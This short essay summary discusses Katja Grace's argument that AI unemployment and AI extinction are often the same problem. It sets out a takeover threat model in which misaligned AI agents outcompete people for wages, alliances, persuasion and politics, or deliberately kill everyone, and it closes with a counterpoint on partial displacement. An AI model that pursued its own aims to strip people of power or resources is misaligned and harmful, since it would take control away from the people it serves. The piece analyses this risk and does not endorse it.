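Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers, argues that unemployment and human extinction are often the same problem (*AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, 2026). She starts from a familiar account of how AI could cause extinction, in which people build AI that is better than them at everything, turn it into agents that act independently, and fail to give those agents the right aims. People then struggle to get resources or influence because they are competing with more capable agents that have other aims.

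At the extreme, a misaligned AI could deliberately kill everyone. Grace thinks AI could also ruin people through ordinary competition, by outdoing them at earning wages, investing, forming alliances, persuading others and winning political arguments. Losing paid work would be the most visible part of a general loss of power. She finds it implausible that people would be too incompetent to employ yet remain good at political strategy. If she is right, a government could not solve a failure of alignment with unemployment benefits, because people might no longer control the government or the money.

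Grace accepts that either outcome could happen without the other. AI that cared about people in the right way could leave them unemployed but safe. A very capable AI could also kill everyone before it had taken many jobs, in which case there would have been no warning in the employment data.

Her argument is most persuasive for AI that surpasses people at everything and pursues its own aims. It applies less well to partial displacement, because people who lose their jobs can still vote, own property and rely on laws that other people enforce. An AI that does exactly what an employer wants can also replace an accountant, and solving alignment would not get her job back.
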